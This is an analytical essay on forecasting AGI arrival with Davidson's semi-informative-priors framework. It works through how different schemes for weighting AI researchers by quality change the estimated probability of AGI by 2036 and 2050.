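A threshold is a tier scheme with weights of one and zero. The forecaster counts only people who meet some standard, such as having published at a leading conference. If 5% of the original 10,000 researchers meet it, the field has 500 effective researchers. After the field expands to 40,000, it has 2,000 if newcomers meet the standard as often. If they meet it half as often, it has 1,250, so effective effort rises 2.5-fold.

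Data on conference papers are easy to collect, but an accepted paper is a consistent measure of quality only if the conference keeps its acceptance standard constant. Submissions to NeurIPS rose nearly sevenfold between 2017 and 2025. If the organisers accept a roughly constant share, the number of "qualified" researchers will grow with submissions, whatever happens to ability. Counting only the field's 100 best researchers, each as one, has the opposite fault, because the total can't grow even if more people reach the same level of ability.

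A stricter definition of who counts as a researcher can also make growth look faster. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that in a new field a narrow measure of research input often grows far faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. For example, Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that research on corn and soybean yields grew about sixfold by a broad measure and more than twentyfold by a narrow one that left out work on things like pesticides. Similarly, a forecaster who counts only researchers who train large neural networks may get a higher growth rate than the full headcount gives.

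### Headcount raised to a power

This scheme needs no data on quality. It defines effective effort as L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is between 0 and 1. The square-root rule sets λ at 1/2, so an increase from 10,000 to 40,000 researchers is an increase from 100 to 200 effective researchers. If headcount grows at a yearly rate g, effective effort grows at (1 + g)^λ − 1 per year.

Economists introduced λ for a different purpose. In the more general form of Jones's model,

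dA/dt = δL^λA^φ

and a value of λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, for instance by duplicating experiments. That can happen even if they are all equally good. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this sort. Their own attempts to fit such models show how weakly data constrain λ. For many fields, no measure of research input explained progress significantly better than setting λ at zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect.

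Ekerdt and Wu's estimates are a rough guide. If headcount rises sixfold and average ability falls 49%, effective effort rises about threefold, growing 2.0% a year instead of 3.2%. This is equivalent to raising headcount to the power of 0.62 (ln 3.06/ln 6). The square-root rule uses a power of 0.5, so it implies a larger fall in average ability than the best available estimate.

A power rule also depends on where the forecaster draws the boundary of a field. *Price's law is not intensive* (2021), a blog post, notes that Price's rule, unlike an 80/20 rule, isn't stable when a field is extended. The same is true of any λ below 1. Under the square-root rule, 40,000 researchers count as 200 if they are treated as one field, but as 400 if they are divided into four subfields of 10,000, such as vision, language, robotics and planning. The growth rate is the same either way if the division applies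 throughout the period, but splitting the field in half partway through would immediately raise effective effort by 41% with no change in the people or their work.

### Spending divided by pay

If employers pay people according to what they contribute, payroll is already weighted by quality. Dividing research spending by a wage gives the number of researchers of a given standard that the money could hire, so the result depends on whose wage is used. Bloom and colleagues constructed the series behind the 4.3% comparison growth rate this way.

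Suppose the original 10,000 researchers earn $100,000 each, for a payroll of $1 billion. The field then grows to 40,000 researchers, average ability falls by 25%, and pay per unit of ability stays the same. Average pay is now $75,000, and payroll is $3 billion. Dividing payroll by $100,000, the pay of a researcher of the original average ability, correctly gives 30,000 effective researchers. Dividing by the new average of $75,000 gives 40,000, with no adjustment for lower quality, because average pay has fallen in proportion to average ability.

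Ekerdt and Wu raise this objection to Bloom's method, which divides research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. A correct series would divide by the wage for a fixed amount of ability, but calculating that wage requires knowing how average ability has changed, which is what the forecaster set out to find.

Pay in AI may also reflect a researcher's access to computation. A company may pay someone very highly to direct an expensive training run, where a small improvement in judgement is worth millions of dollars. If access to computation doubled everyone's pay in the example, payroll would be $6 billion and the method would give 60,000 effective researchers. Using total research spending instead of payroll is worse, since much of the money buys computer time, including time for AI systems that do research. Clancy points out that actual budgets buy both researchers and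 equipment. Large budgets may also bid up salaries, so that doubling spending buys much less than twice the research.

### Weights from citations or measured progress

The last scheme weights researchers by what they have produced. To weight by citations, a forecaster needs publication records for everyone in the field and a rule for dividing credit between co-authors. The main problem over a period as long as AI's history is citation inflation. If reference lists grow longer, the average researcher collects more citations without doing better work. A 25% rise in citations per researcher from longer reference lists would turn the fourfold growth in the example into fivefold.

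Ranking researchers against others in the same year removes citation inflation, but it also removes any change in average quality, just as percentile tiers do. A better design compares people who entered the field at different times but published in the same year, as Ekerdt and Wu did with patents. Longer reference lists then affect both groups alike. The groups still differ in experience, though, and citations may still not measure quality.

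A more basic flaw of weights based on measured progress is that they miss any growth in effort that doesn't speed up progress. Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 thesis, which Clancy describes, compared the number of authors in several areas of machine learning with the rate of improvement on standard benchmarks. In computer vision, the number of authors rose about tenfold but progress did not speed up. Measuring effort by progress would therefore imply that effective effort hadn't grown at all, and the same would apply to the field of 40,000 if its progress stayed steady.

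That conclusion treats research output as a measure of research input. Steady progress from a growing workforce may mean that the researchers have become worse, or that the remaining problems are harder. Jones's model already allows for harder problems through φ, and the 1% trial therefore does too. Lowering the quality weights to account for the same slowdown would count it twice. Using patents risks a similar mistake because, as Erdil and colleagues note, economists use them to measure both research input and research output.

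### Growth rates in the worked example

At the baseline AI growth rate of 11% a year, a field takes 13.3 years to quadruple. The table shows each result as yearly growth over that period and as the power of headcount that would give the same growth.

| Scheme | Assumption | Growth in effective effort | Yearly growth | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed weights | Newcomers resemble existing researchers | 4.0-fold | 11.0% | 1.00 |
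| Tiers | All newcomers join the lowest tier | 3.2-fold | 9.2% | 0.84 |
| Threshold | Newcomers clear it half as often | 2.5-fold | 7.1% | 0.66 |
| Power of headcount | λ = 1/2 | 2.0-fold | 5.4% | 0.50 |
| Spending divided by pay | Ability falls 25%; wage for fixed ability | 3.0-fold | 8.6% | 0.79 |
| Spending divided by pay | The same, but computation doubles pay | 6.0-fold | 14.4% | 1.29 |
| Citations | Longer reference lists add 25% | 5.0-fold | 12.9% | 1.16 |
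| Measured progress | Progress stays steady | None | 0% | 0.00 |

The equivalent power makes the schemes easy to compare, but a value that fits one expansion may not fit the next. If the field quadruples again, to 160,000, and all the newcomers again join the lowest tier, effective effort rises 3.75-fold and the equivalent λ increases from 0.84 to 0.95. Average quality has little further to fall because the original elite is now a small part of the total. Effective effort would keep growing much more slowly than headcount only if each wave of recruits were worse than the one before.

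Ekerdt and Wu draw the same distinction for the whole economy. The decline they measure depends on the share of the labour force in research, so it would stop if that share levelled off, even if the number of researchers kept rising. Duplication of effort would continue, because it depends on the number of researchers. A forecaster who applies a single λ below 1 from 1956 to 2050 therefore assumes either that duplication causes the diminishing returns or that the AI field will keep recruiting weaker and weaker candidates for nearly a century.

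## When a quality weight changes the answer and when it cancels out

In the researcher-year version, a trial is a percentage increase in AI's own cumulative effort. If the average AI researcher has always been three times as productive as the average researcher elsewhere, the probability of AGI stays the same, because tripling all of AI's effort leaves its percentage increases unchanged. A weighting rule that stays the same from 1956 to 2050 therefore matters only if it changes how fast effort grows in AI relative to a typical field.

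### Why a constant multiplier has no effect

Let R(a) and R(b) be cumulative effort at two dates, and give every researcher-year a weight of c, including those before 1956. Cumulative effort becomes cR(a) and cR(b), and the number of 1% trials between the two dates is

ln(cR(b)/cR(a)) / ln(1.01) = ln(R(b)/R(a)) / ln(1.01)

The multiplier c cancels out, so the values for past and future trials stay the same, and so does the probability. The comparison field can have a different multiplier because its growth is also measured only against its own past.

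Many choices about weights therefore have no effect on the forecast. Counting a doctoral student as half a researcher gives the same forecast as counting them as a whole one if students have always made up the same share of the field. The best 1% can have a weight of 10 or 1,000 if people of that calibre have always been 1% of researchers. Even a database that misses three-quarters of the field doesn't change the forecast if it misses three-quarters every year.

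A quality multiplier cancels out only if it never changes. If AI researchers had become twice as productive in 2000, cumulative effort would have grown faster than headcount for some years afterwards, and the trial counts would change.

### Headcount to a power

Powers of headcount do change growth. If headcount grows by 11% a year, headcount to the power λ grows by a factor of 1.11^λ, and the logarithm of that factor is λ ln(1.11). With steady growth, the cumulative total grows at the same rate. If both AI and the comparison field follow the rule, the growth ratio is

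k = λ ln(1.11) / (λ ln(1.043)) = ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) ≈ 2.48

So λ cancels whatever its value, and the forecaster doesn't need to choose one.

Davidson makes this argument in a footnote about diminishing returns to parallel research from duplicated effort. He left the power λ at 1 because he needed only the speed of AI progress relative to the average field, and a lower power would affect both alike. The algebra is the same if λ represents falling researcher quality instead.

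If the two powers differ, k is 2.48 times the ratio of AI's λ to the comparison field's. Take λ = 1/2 from the square-root rule and apply it to AI alone. Then k falls to 1.24, which gives 86.8 trials by the end of 2026, another 12.4 by 2036 and 29.75 by 2050:

by 2036: 12.4/(299 + 86.8 + 12.4) = 12.4/398.2 ≈ 3.1%

by 2050: 29.75/(299 + 86.8 + 29.75) = 29.75/415.5 ≈ 7.2%

The baseline results are 5.0% and 11.2%. Taking the square root for AI alone reduces the field's unusually fast growth to a nearly ordinary rate, which removes most of the gap between the baseline and the calendar-year results (2.6% and 6.1%).

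In the growth model, when research effort grows steadily, technology grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of headcount. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort. Davidson's method treats the ratio as the same in AI as in other fields, so φ cancels along with λ. Applying the square root to AI alone, with φ unchanged, requires the strong assumption that AI has half the returns to research of a typical field.

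### What "effective researchers" already include

The AI growth rate of 11% comes from a count of papers and isn't adjusted for quality. If the comparison rate of 4.3% is already adjusted, only the AI rate needs correcting.

The figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which starts with American investment in "intellectual property products". Most of this is research and development, but it also includes the creation of software, music, books and films. The paper divides each year's total by the average pay of male graduates to get a number of "effective researchers", which has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or by 4.3% a year.

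This number isn't a headcount. Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an OECD essay that borrows the paper's title. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years, but if half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500 people. The measure would grow faster than headcount if spending on equipment grew faster than salaries.

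Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure also accounts for falling talent among researchers, because less able recruits earn less and so add less to total spending. This is their main reason for leaving λ at 1 in their central results, since a lower value would partly repeat the adjustment.

Ekerdt and Wu object that dividing by average pay cancels this adjustment. But Bloom and colleagues divide by the average pay of all male graduates, not just researchers, so the adjustment cancels only to the extent that graduates' average ability has fallen along with researchers'.

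They concede in a footnote that rising college attendance may have had this effect. They describe the result there as an overstated rise in research productivity, though a wage that rises too slowly would overstate research effort. As a check, they divided spending by GDP per person instead of the wage and got similar results.

Ekerdt and Wu's July 2026 appendix compares their own count of American researchers with Bloom's effective number, which is close to a direct test. The two have grown by similar amounts since 1960. If Bloom's method had removed a large decline in ability, Bloom's series should have grown much more slowly than the headcount. The test isn't conclusive, because rising equipment spending could have hidden such a decline, but it suggests that 4.3% is closer to a headcount growth rate than its name implies.

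This growth rate is certainly not that of the square root of the number of American researchers. If it were, the number would have had to grow by 8.8% a year, or more than a hundredfold between 1960 and 2017, but Ekerdt and Wu count a rise of a little over sixfold.

### Pay and very unequal contributions

Even with the right reference wage, Bloom's method weights researchers by what they earn. A researcher who earns twice the reference wage counts as two, and one whose work is worth 20 times as much as a reference researcher's counts as 20 only if they earn 20 times the reference wage.

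Researchers' pay seems to be less unequal than that. In Ekerdt and Wu's charts, the variance of the logarithm of researchers' earnings is at most about 0.35. If earnings follow a log-normal distribution, the best-paid 1% receive about 4% of the total. This is close to the top 1%'s share of scientific papers in Daniel and Todd's review, but well below the 7% share of citations. The charts leave out anyone who works 48 hours or more a week, probably including many of the highest earners.

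Underweighting the best people doesn't change the measured growth in effort if their share of the field stays constant. In a field of 10,000, for example, 100 stars might each contribute 20 times as much as an ordinary researcher but earn only four times as much. If the field grows to 40,000 with 400 stars, both true effort and effort measured by pay quadruple. If the number of stars stays at 100 instead, true effort rises from 11,900 to 41,900, or 3.5-fold, while the measure based on pay rises 3.9-fold and so misses most of the fall in average quality.

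### Adjusting AI alone or both sides

Besides Bloom's defence of his measure, another argument for adjusting AI alone is that AI has grown unusually fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication and shortages of talent would be worst if a country tried to double its research within a year, and milder if it expanded gradually. At 11% growth AI doubles in under seven years, while a field growing at 4.3% takes more than 16, so perhaps AI should have a lower λ than other fields.

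However, using the same λ for both fields already discounts AI researchers more, because AI has grown faster. With λ = 1/2, the average weight of a researcher falls by 5.1% a year in AI and by 2.1% in the comparison field. Giving AI a lower λ assumes that the gap between the fields is even larger, which requires evidence about AI in particular.

The argument for adjusting both AI and the comparison fields is that the comparison rate already reflects problems with research quality. Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 rests partly on how long other ambitious projects took, and weak recruits and duplicated experiments affected those times too. Correcting AI alone would penalise it for problems that the other fields shared. The square-root rule was also a claim about scientific fields in general, not AI specifically.

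This argument is stronger, so a power of headcount should apply to both sides, which leaves the baseline at 5.0% by 2036 and 11.2% by 2050. The lower figures of 3.1% and 7.2% are useful as a severe case for someone with good reason to think that expansion diluted talent far more in AI than in other fields.

Other weighting rules don't cancel out even if they apply to both AI and the comparison field. Suppose ability falls by the same percentage every year in all fields, regardless of how fast each field grows. That could happen if the cause lies outside research, and in Ekerdt and Wu's model nearly all of the decline comes from the spread of college education. Their 49% fall between 1960 and 2017 is just under 1.2% a year. Applying that decline to both reduces AI's growth from 11% to 9.7% and the comparison field's from 4.3% to 3.1%. The growth ratio rises to 3.06, because the slower field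 loses a larger share of its growth, and the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 5.0% to 5.6%.

If Bloom and colleagues are right, the 4.3% already includes the fall in ability, so only AI's growth needs correcting, and the result is 4.6%. The two teams' disagreement about the right wage therefore changes the result by about one percentage point by 2036 and two by 2050, and the baseline lies between their figures. This calculation is rough because it applies an American estimate for 1960 to 2017 to AI research worldwide and to other periods. Still, the disagreement would have to be far larger to justify abandoning the baseline.

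| Treatment | Growth ratio k | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any λ, the same for AI and the comparison field | 2.48 | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| λ of 1/2 for AI and 2/3 for the comparison field | 1.86 | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| λ of 1/2 for AI alone | 1.24 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Ability falls 1.2% a year, AI alone corrected | 2.20 | 4.6% | 10.4% |
| Ability falls 1.2% a year, both corrected | 3.06 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
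| Comparison growth of 8.6%, no quality weights | 1.26 | 3.2% | 7.3% |

### A comparison rate of 4.3% or 8.6%

Davidson's alternative comparison rate of 8.6% has almost the same effect as taking the square root for AI alone. Because ln(1.086) is 1.96 times ln(1.043), the higher rate nearly halves k, and the probability of AGI becomes 3.2% by 2036 and 7.3% by 2050.

The two adjustments give similar results, but one accounts for how much researchers contribute as a field expands, and the other for how fast ordinary fields expand. Applying both would reduce k to 0.63 and the probabilities to 1.8% and 4.2%, below even the calendar-year results. It would mean that AI's effective effort had grown more slowly than a typical field's, even though its headcount grew faster than 8.6% a year.

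Ideally, the comparison rate would be the average growth rate of the fields whose histories informed the 1/300. The 8.6% figure is the upper end of the range for individual fields, so it works best as a stress test. A central estimate could still reasonably be somewhat above 4.3%.

Such a rate is uncertain even for a single field. In semiconductors, the closest of Bloom's case studies to AI, effective research on packing more transistors onto a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8% a year. Using that as the comparison rate would give a 3.7% chance of AGI by 2036 and 8.5% by 2050. But Bloom and colleagues also varied which companies' spending they counted. A narrow measure grew by 4.8% a year, which would give a 4.7% chance by 2036, and a broad one grew by 7.6%, which would give 3.4%. Counting only Intel's spending gives growth of 13.6% a year, because Intel was tiny in 1971.

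Chip research was also booming, so it probably grew faster than the typical field. Keeping 4.3% as the baseline is reasonable on this evidence, but the choice matters more than most decisions about quality weights because nothing offsets a change in the comparison rate.

### Why faster growth has a limited effect

Some weighting rules speed up growth. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Michael Kremer's suggestion that λ could exceed 1, because researchers in a larger network help one another. Applying a λ of 1.5 to AI alone raises k by half but the probability of AGI by only a quarter, to 6.2% by 2036 and 13.8% by 2050.

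The reason is that constant growth adds past failures and future trials in the same proportion. There are 70k trials before the end of 2026 and 10k in the following ten years, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is

P = 10k/(299 + 80k) = (10/80) × 80k/(299 + 80k)

The first factor, 10/80 = 0.125, is the share of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 that lies after 2026. The second is the probability that someone in 1956 would have assigned to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. In the baseline case the second factor is 0.399, so P is 5.0%. Only the second factor depends on growth, and a probability can't exceed 1, so P stays below 12.5% for 2036 and below 25.5% for 2050, however fast effort grows.

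At the limit, the forecast reduces to the rule of thumb that something that has gone on for 70 years has a 10/80 chance of ending in the next ten. Davidson found the same kind of cap when he raised the first-trial probability instead of the growth rate. His cap was 20%, or 16/80, because he conditioned on no AGI by the end of 2020.

Realistic growth rates give probabilities far below the limit. Research effort would have to grow by 17% every year for the probability of AGI by 2036 to reach half the limit, or 6.25%. If the number of researchers had doubled every year, the probability would still be only 10.2%, and at that rate a field of ten people in 1956 would have employed everyone on Earth by 1985.

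The limits depend on the other inputs. With half a virtual success, failures count for more, and the limits fall to 6.5% (1 − √(70/80)) by 2036 and 13.7% by 2050. Starting the count in 2000 removes most of the failures and raises the limits to 28% (10/36) by 2036 and 48% (24/50) by 2050. If quality-weighted effort grew slowly before 2026 and then accelerated sharply, future trials would increase without a matching increase in past failures, and the probability by 2036 could exceed 12.5%.

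## Weighting past research: the number of trials already elapsed

When growth is constant, changing the growth rate changes the number of past failures and the number of future trials by the same proportion. Weights that favour one past period over another break that link, so they can change the number of past failures a lot while barely changing the number of future trials, or the reverse.

The number of elapsed trials depends on a single ratio. Write R(1956) for all effort up to the start year and R(2026) for all effort up to the end of 2026. Then

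n₀ = ln(R(2026)/R(1956)) / ln(1.043)

In the baseline case, cumulative effort has multiplied by 1.11⁷⁰, or about 1,488, which gives 173.5 trials. This count depends on cumulative effort at the two dates, but not on how effort grew between them. The forecast therefore depends partly on how much AI research people had done before the field had a name, which nobody has measured.

### The stock of effort in 1956

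Davidson fills this gap by assuming that AI technology, and therefore cumulative effort, was already growing at a steady rate by 1956. The starting stock of effort is then 9.6 times the effort in 1956, or 96 researcher-years for a field of ten people. This is equivalent to assuming that the field had always grown at 11% a year, with one researcher in 1934 and less than one before that.

He believes economists routinely make this kind of assumption. For a newly founded field, it is a convenience, and the true figure could be far from 96. The total before 1956 might be ten researcher-years if we count only deliberate attempts to build thinking machines, or a thousand if we count the relevant work in logic, statistics and control engineering.

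Cutting the stock of pre-1956 research to a tenth of its steady-state size raises the elapsed trials to 228 and lowers the probability of AGI to 4.5% by 2036 and 10.1% by 2050. Increasing it to ten times its steady-state size lowers the trials to 119 and raises the probabilities to 5.6% and 12.4%. Each tenfold change in the stock changes the number of trials by about 55, since ln(10)/ln(1.043) ≈ 54.7. A larger stock makes AGI more likely because later research is then a smaller proportional advance, so fewer trials have failed. With no stock at all, the number of failed trials would be infinite and the probability of AGI would be zero.

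The number of future trials barely changes in any of these cases. In the baseline, the 1956 stock makes up less than 0.1% of cumulative effort by 2026, so its size hardly affects how fast the total grows from then on.

### Counting the founding decades ten times

Suppose every researcher-year from 1956 to 1976 counts as ten, and the 1956 stock is set at 100 units. If the stock grows 11% a year, researchers add about 706 units over the first 20 years and 148,000 over the next 50, for a total of 148,800. The extra weight raises the 706 units to 7,062 and the total to about 155,200.

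That is an increase of only 4%. Nearly two-thirds of all AI research up to the end of 2026 took place in the last ten years, so even a tenfold weight on the founding decades makes little difference to the total. If the stock before 1956 keeps its old weight, the ratio rises from 1,488 to 1,552 and the elapsed trials from 173.5 to 174.5. Future trials fall slightly, to 24.15 by 2036 and 58.58 by 2050, because the same future work now adds to a larger total. The probabilities are

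by 2036: 24.15/(299 + 174.51 + 24.15) = 24.15/497.66 ≈ 4.9%

by 2050: 58.58/(299 + 174.51 + 58.58) = 58.58/532.09 ≈ 11.0%

Now give the stock before 1956 the same tenfold weight. It grows from 100 units to 1,000, and the total for 2026 rises to about 156,100. The ratio collapses from 1,488 to 156, which leaves 120 elapsed trials:

by 2036: 24.06/(299 + 119.95 + 24.06) = 24.06/443.01 ≈ 5.4%

by 2050: 58.45/(299 + 119.95 + 58.45) = 58.45/477.40 ≈ 12.2%

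The table shows where the trials go.

| Weights | Trials 1956–76 | Trials 1976–2026 | All elapsed trials | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, every researcher-year counts once | 49.6 | 123.9 | 173.5 | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| 1956–76 counts tenfold, earlier stock does not | 101.5 | 73.1 | 174.5 | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| 1956–76 and the earlier stock both count tenfold | 49.6 | 70.4 | 120.0 | 5.4% | 12.2% |

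In both weighted cases, the 50 years after 1976 contribute over 50 fewer trials than in the baseline, because later researchers are adding to a much larger stock of past work. If research from before the founding decades keeps its old weight, the founders' work is very large relative to it, and those decades make up the loss by contributing 101.5 trials instead of 49.6. If the earlier research gets the extra weight too, the founders' work stands in the same proportion to it as in the baseline, so the founding decades still contribute 49.6 trials and don't offset the later loss.

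The direction reverses, and the number of elapsed trials starts to fall, once the earlier stock has more than about 1.04 times its old weight. The 2036 forecast returns to its baseline value at about 1.75 times that old weight and is higher for any weight above that.

Leaving the stock unchanged implies that the average quality of AI research rose tenfold in 1956, which is implausible because the people who met at Dartmouth that summer were already working on these questions with much the same ability. Anyone who thinks the founders deserve a large weight should probably also apply it to research before 1956, so 5.4% and 12.2% are the more coherent pair.

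The founders may deserve extra weight because a handful of people, drawn to an unfashionable problem, produced ideas such as heuristic search and trainable neural networks, on which thousands of later researchers have built. A year of their work might well be worth ten ordinary ones. The argument against extra weight is that the founders also had the easiest problems, which the 1% trial already allows for.

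For the same reason, the slowdown that Besiroglu found in computer vision is not evidence that earlier researchers were more capable. The same holds for natural language processing and machine learning on graphs, where Clancy's newsletter, What's New Under the Sun, reports that the slowdown also occurs. A quality weight should cover only the difference between the two generations that would remain if both had faced the same problems.

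A factor of ten is also much larger than the roughly twofold difference in ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate. Counting all work before 1976 twice instead of ten times gives 157 elapsed trials and probabilities of AGI of 5.1% by 2036 and 11.5% by 2050, barely different from the baseline.

### Falling quality in the hiring boom after 2012

Demand for AI researchers rose sharply after 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Fast expansion can lower the average quality of recruits. Ekerdt and Wu cite Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, who found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its PhD programmes after 2002.

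The evidence for computing is mixed. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked computer science authors on the preprint server arXiv, dividing each paper equally among its authors. The number of active authors nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, to about 309,000, and two-thirds of those active in 2025 had joined since 2021. In 2025 these newcomers averaged 0.33 papers each, a third as many as authors active in both years.

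Average output per author hardly changed despite this apparent dilution, going from 0.498 papers in 2021 to 0.493 in 2025, because the authors who stayed raised their output by 41% and many of those who left had published little. About three-quarters of the authors who first posted a computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so most newcomers were not beginners.

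Over a longer period, Li and colleagues find that output per author fell by 14.9% between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, as research teams grew faster than the number of papers each person appeared on. The 11% baseline growth rate already includes this decline, because it comes from a count of papers, which is the number of authors multiplied by papers per author. Subtracting the decline from the baseline would therefore count it twice. A further correction would be justified only if the value of the average paper had fallen, which Li and colleagues do not measure.

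There is no direct estimate for AI, so the best available rate is the 1.2% yearly fall in ability implied by Ekerdt and Wu's figures for American research as a whole. Applying this rate to AI is an assumption, and it may still overlap with the paper counts if less able researchers publish less. This scenario assumes that average quality was constant until the end of 2012, fell by 1.2% a year until the end of 2026, and stays constant after that, while headcount grows by 11% a year throughout.

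Average quality is then about 16% lower in 2026 than in 2012, and the number of elapsed trials falls from 173.5 to 171.7. This alone would raise the probability of AGI very slightly. But the number of future trials also falls, from 24.8 to 23.4 by 2036 and from 59.5 to 57.5 by 2050. The resulting probability of AGI is 4.7% by 2036 and 10.9% by 2050.

A harsher, purely hypothetical decline of 5% a year would halve average quality by 2026. The number of elapsed trials would drop to 166.2, and the number of future trials would drop to 19.0 by 2036 and 50.7 by 2050. The chance of AGI would then be 3.9% by 2036 and 9.8% by 2050.

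A decline in researcher quality that ends by 2026 still reduces the number of future trials. A trial is a percentage increase in all the effort so far, so the number of trials in a year depends on how large that year's effort is compared with the accumulated total. In the baseline, the field is working at a yearly rate equal to 10.4% of the total at the end of 2026. With 14 years of 5% annual decline, that rate is only 6.9%, because the total still includes the better work of earlier years, while the average researcher is now half as good. Even if quality never falls again, cumulative effort will take many years to return to 11% growth.

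Davidson noticed the same two opposing effects when he considered a change in headcount growth. If the field had grown by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% afterwards, fewer trials would have failed by 2020 than with 16% growth throughout. But fewer trials would also follow by 2036, because the total takes time to catch up with the workforce's faster growth. Which effect is larger depends on the inputs. In the hiring-boom case, the loss of future trials matters more because the first-trial probability is low. With 299 in the denominator, losing a few of the 173.5 past failures makes little difference, while every future trial lost directly reduces the numerator.

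### Trading past failures for a different first-trial probability

The starting stock and the start year are both hard to settle, but a forecaster doesn't have to settle them separately. Davidson compares two observers, each with one virtual success. One starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and sees ten failures. The other starts with 1/20 and has seen none. Both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success, and after ten more failures both will give 1/30. Their beliefs are identical from here on, so how they reached them makes no practical difference.

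This follows from the updating formula, E(p) = 1/(N + n/v). If m trials failed before the chosen start year, a forecaster can leave them out and replace N with

N′ = N + m/v

For example, Davidson notes that a first-trial probability of 1/100 in 5000 BC, followed by 139 weighted failures before 1956, is the same as a first-trial probability of 1/239 in 1956. (His footnote multiplies m by v where his own updating formula requires division. With one virtual success, as here, the answer is the same.)

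Moving the baseline's start back to 1945, the date of the first digital computer, adds 11 years of failure, or 27.3 trials. This is equivalent to starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/327, and it gives a 4.7% chance of AGI by 2036 and 10.6% by 2050. Other changes raise the equivalent first-trial probability. Starting in 2000 is equivalent to starting in 1956 with 1/191, and a tenfold starting stock is close to starting with 1/245. All these values are well inside Davidson's preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, so disputes about what counts as AI research before 1956 affect the forecast much less than uncertainty about the first-trial probability does.

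Changing the first-trial probability can't fully reproduce the effect of a recent fall in quality, because the fall changes how much each future year adds. A first-trial probability of 1/436 would match the 3.9% chance of AGI by 2036 under the harsher decline, but it would give 8.9% by 2050 instead of 9.8%.

Because a change in the number of past failures can be restated as a change in the first-trial probability, it is easy to count one adjustment twice. A forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability to 1/327 because of the failures between 1945 and 1956 must then start the count in 1956. Giving all work before 1976 a tenfold weight removes 53.6 past failures, which has the same effect on the denominator as raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/246. A forecaster who did both would credit the founders twice and get a probability of AGI of 6.2% by 2036 and 13.8% by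 2050.

Both changes together could also be right if founders were exceptional in every field. If a typical field's first 20 years and earlier stock also counted tenfold, the 299 years behind the 1/300 would contain only about 244 weighted trials, and the first-trial probability would have to rise. But this is a claim about the history of science in general, so admiration for the founders of AI is not evidence for it.

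## Projecting quality-weighted effort to 2036 and 2050

The baseline case assumes that research effort will keep growing by 11% a year until 2050. Growth could slow if the field runs short of able people, so that each new recruit adds less than the last. If AI systems take over part of the research, effort could grow much faster than the number of researchers. Either development would change only the number of trials after 2026, not the 173.5 that have already failed by the end of that year.

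### How quickly the total responds

Let h be current yearly effort divided by all the effort so far. In the baseline case it is 0.104 at the end of 2026. Suppose that effort then grows at a new continuous rate g, which is ln(1 + yearly growth). After t years, yearly effort equals he^(gt) times the 2026 total. Adding this up over T years gives h(e^(gT) − 1)/g, so the number of future calendar-equivalent trials is

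f = ln[1 + h(e^(gT) − 1)/g] / ln(1 + comparison growth rate)

If effort keeps growing at its old rate, then g equals h, so the square bracket reduces to e^(gT) and the formula gives the familiar 2.48 trials a year. If effort stops growing, the bracket becomes 1 + hT.

The formula shows the same lag as in the hiring-boom case. If growth in effort jumps from 11% to 50% a year in 2027, the first year contains only 2.9 trials, barely more than the baseline's 2.5. The tenth year contains 9.1, still short of the 9.6 a year in a field that had always grown by 50%.

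The formula also quantifies Davidson's comparison of steady 16% growth with 11% growth until 2020 and 16% afterwards. With his conditioning date and a first-trial probability of 1/300, steady growth gives 226 failed trials and 56 future ones, while the late acceleration gives 159 and 49. Having fewer failed trials raises the probability of AGI by 2036 and having fewer future trials lowers it. These effects almost exactly offset each other, giving 9.71% for steady growth and 9.66% for the late acceleration. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failed trials matter more, and the late acceleration gives the higher probability, 16.0% against 14.8%. Davidson reports effects in the same directions. He concludes that someone who expects faster growth than in the past can apply the faster rate to the whole period and get a fairly accurate answer.

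Applying a new growth rate to the whole period from 1956 works for a step from 11% to 16% but fails for large ones. With 50% growth, this shortcut gives a 9.0% probability of AGI by 2036 and 19.2% by 2050. If the 50% growth begins only in 2027, the formula gives 12.1% and 29.6%. The shortcut adds hundreds of past failed trials that never took place, and these lower the probability by more than the extra future trials raise it.

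### A field that runs short of talent

Suppose the number of researchers keeps growing by 11% a year, but from 2027 effective effort grows only half as fast, at 5.5%. There are then 20.6 future trials by 2036 and 42.9 by 2050:

by 2036: 20.6/(299 + 173.5 + 20.6) = 20.6/493.1 ≈ 4.2%

by 2050: 42.9/(299 + 173.5 + 42.9) = 42.9/515.4 ≈ 8.3%

In the baseline, the probability of AGI is 5.0% by 2036 and 11.2% by 2050. Halving the growth rate lowers the 2036 probability by less than a fifth, because yearly effort starts as a large share of the cumulative total and that share shrinks slowly. After ten years of slower growth, it is still 7.5%. Even if effective effort never rose above its 2026 level, the probability of AGI would be 3.5% by 2036 and 5.9% by 2050.

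The halving is severe as a forecast about quality alone. It implies that the average researcher's weight falls by 5% a year, to 60% of its 2026 level by 2036 and 30% by 2050. If the weight instead fell by 1.2% a year from 2027, the rate implied by Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall only to 4.8%, and the probability by 2050 only to 10.5%.

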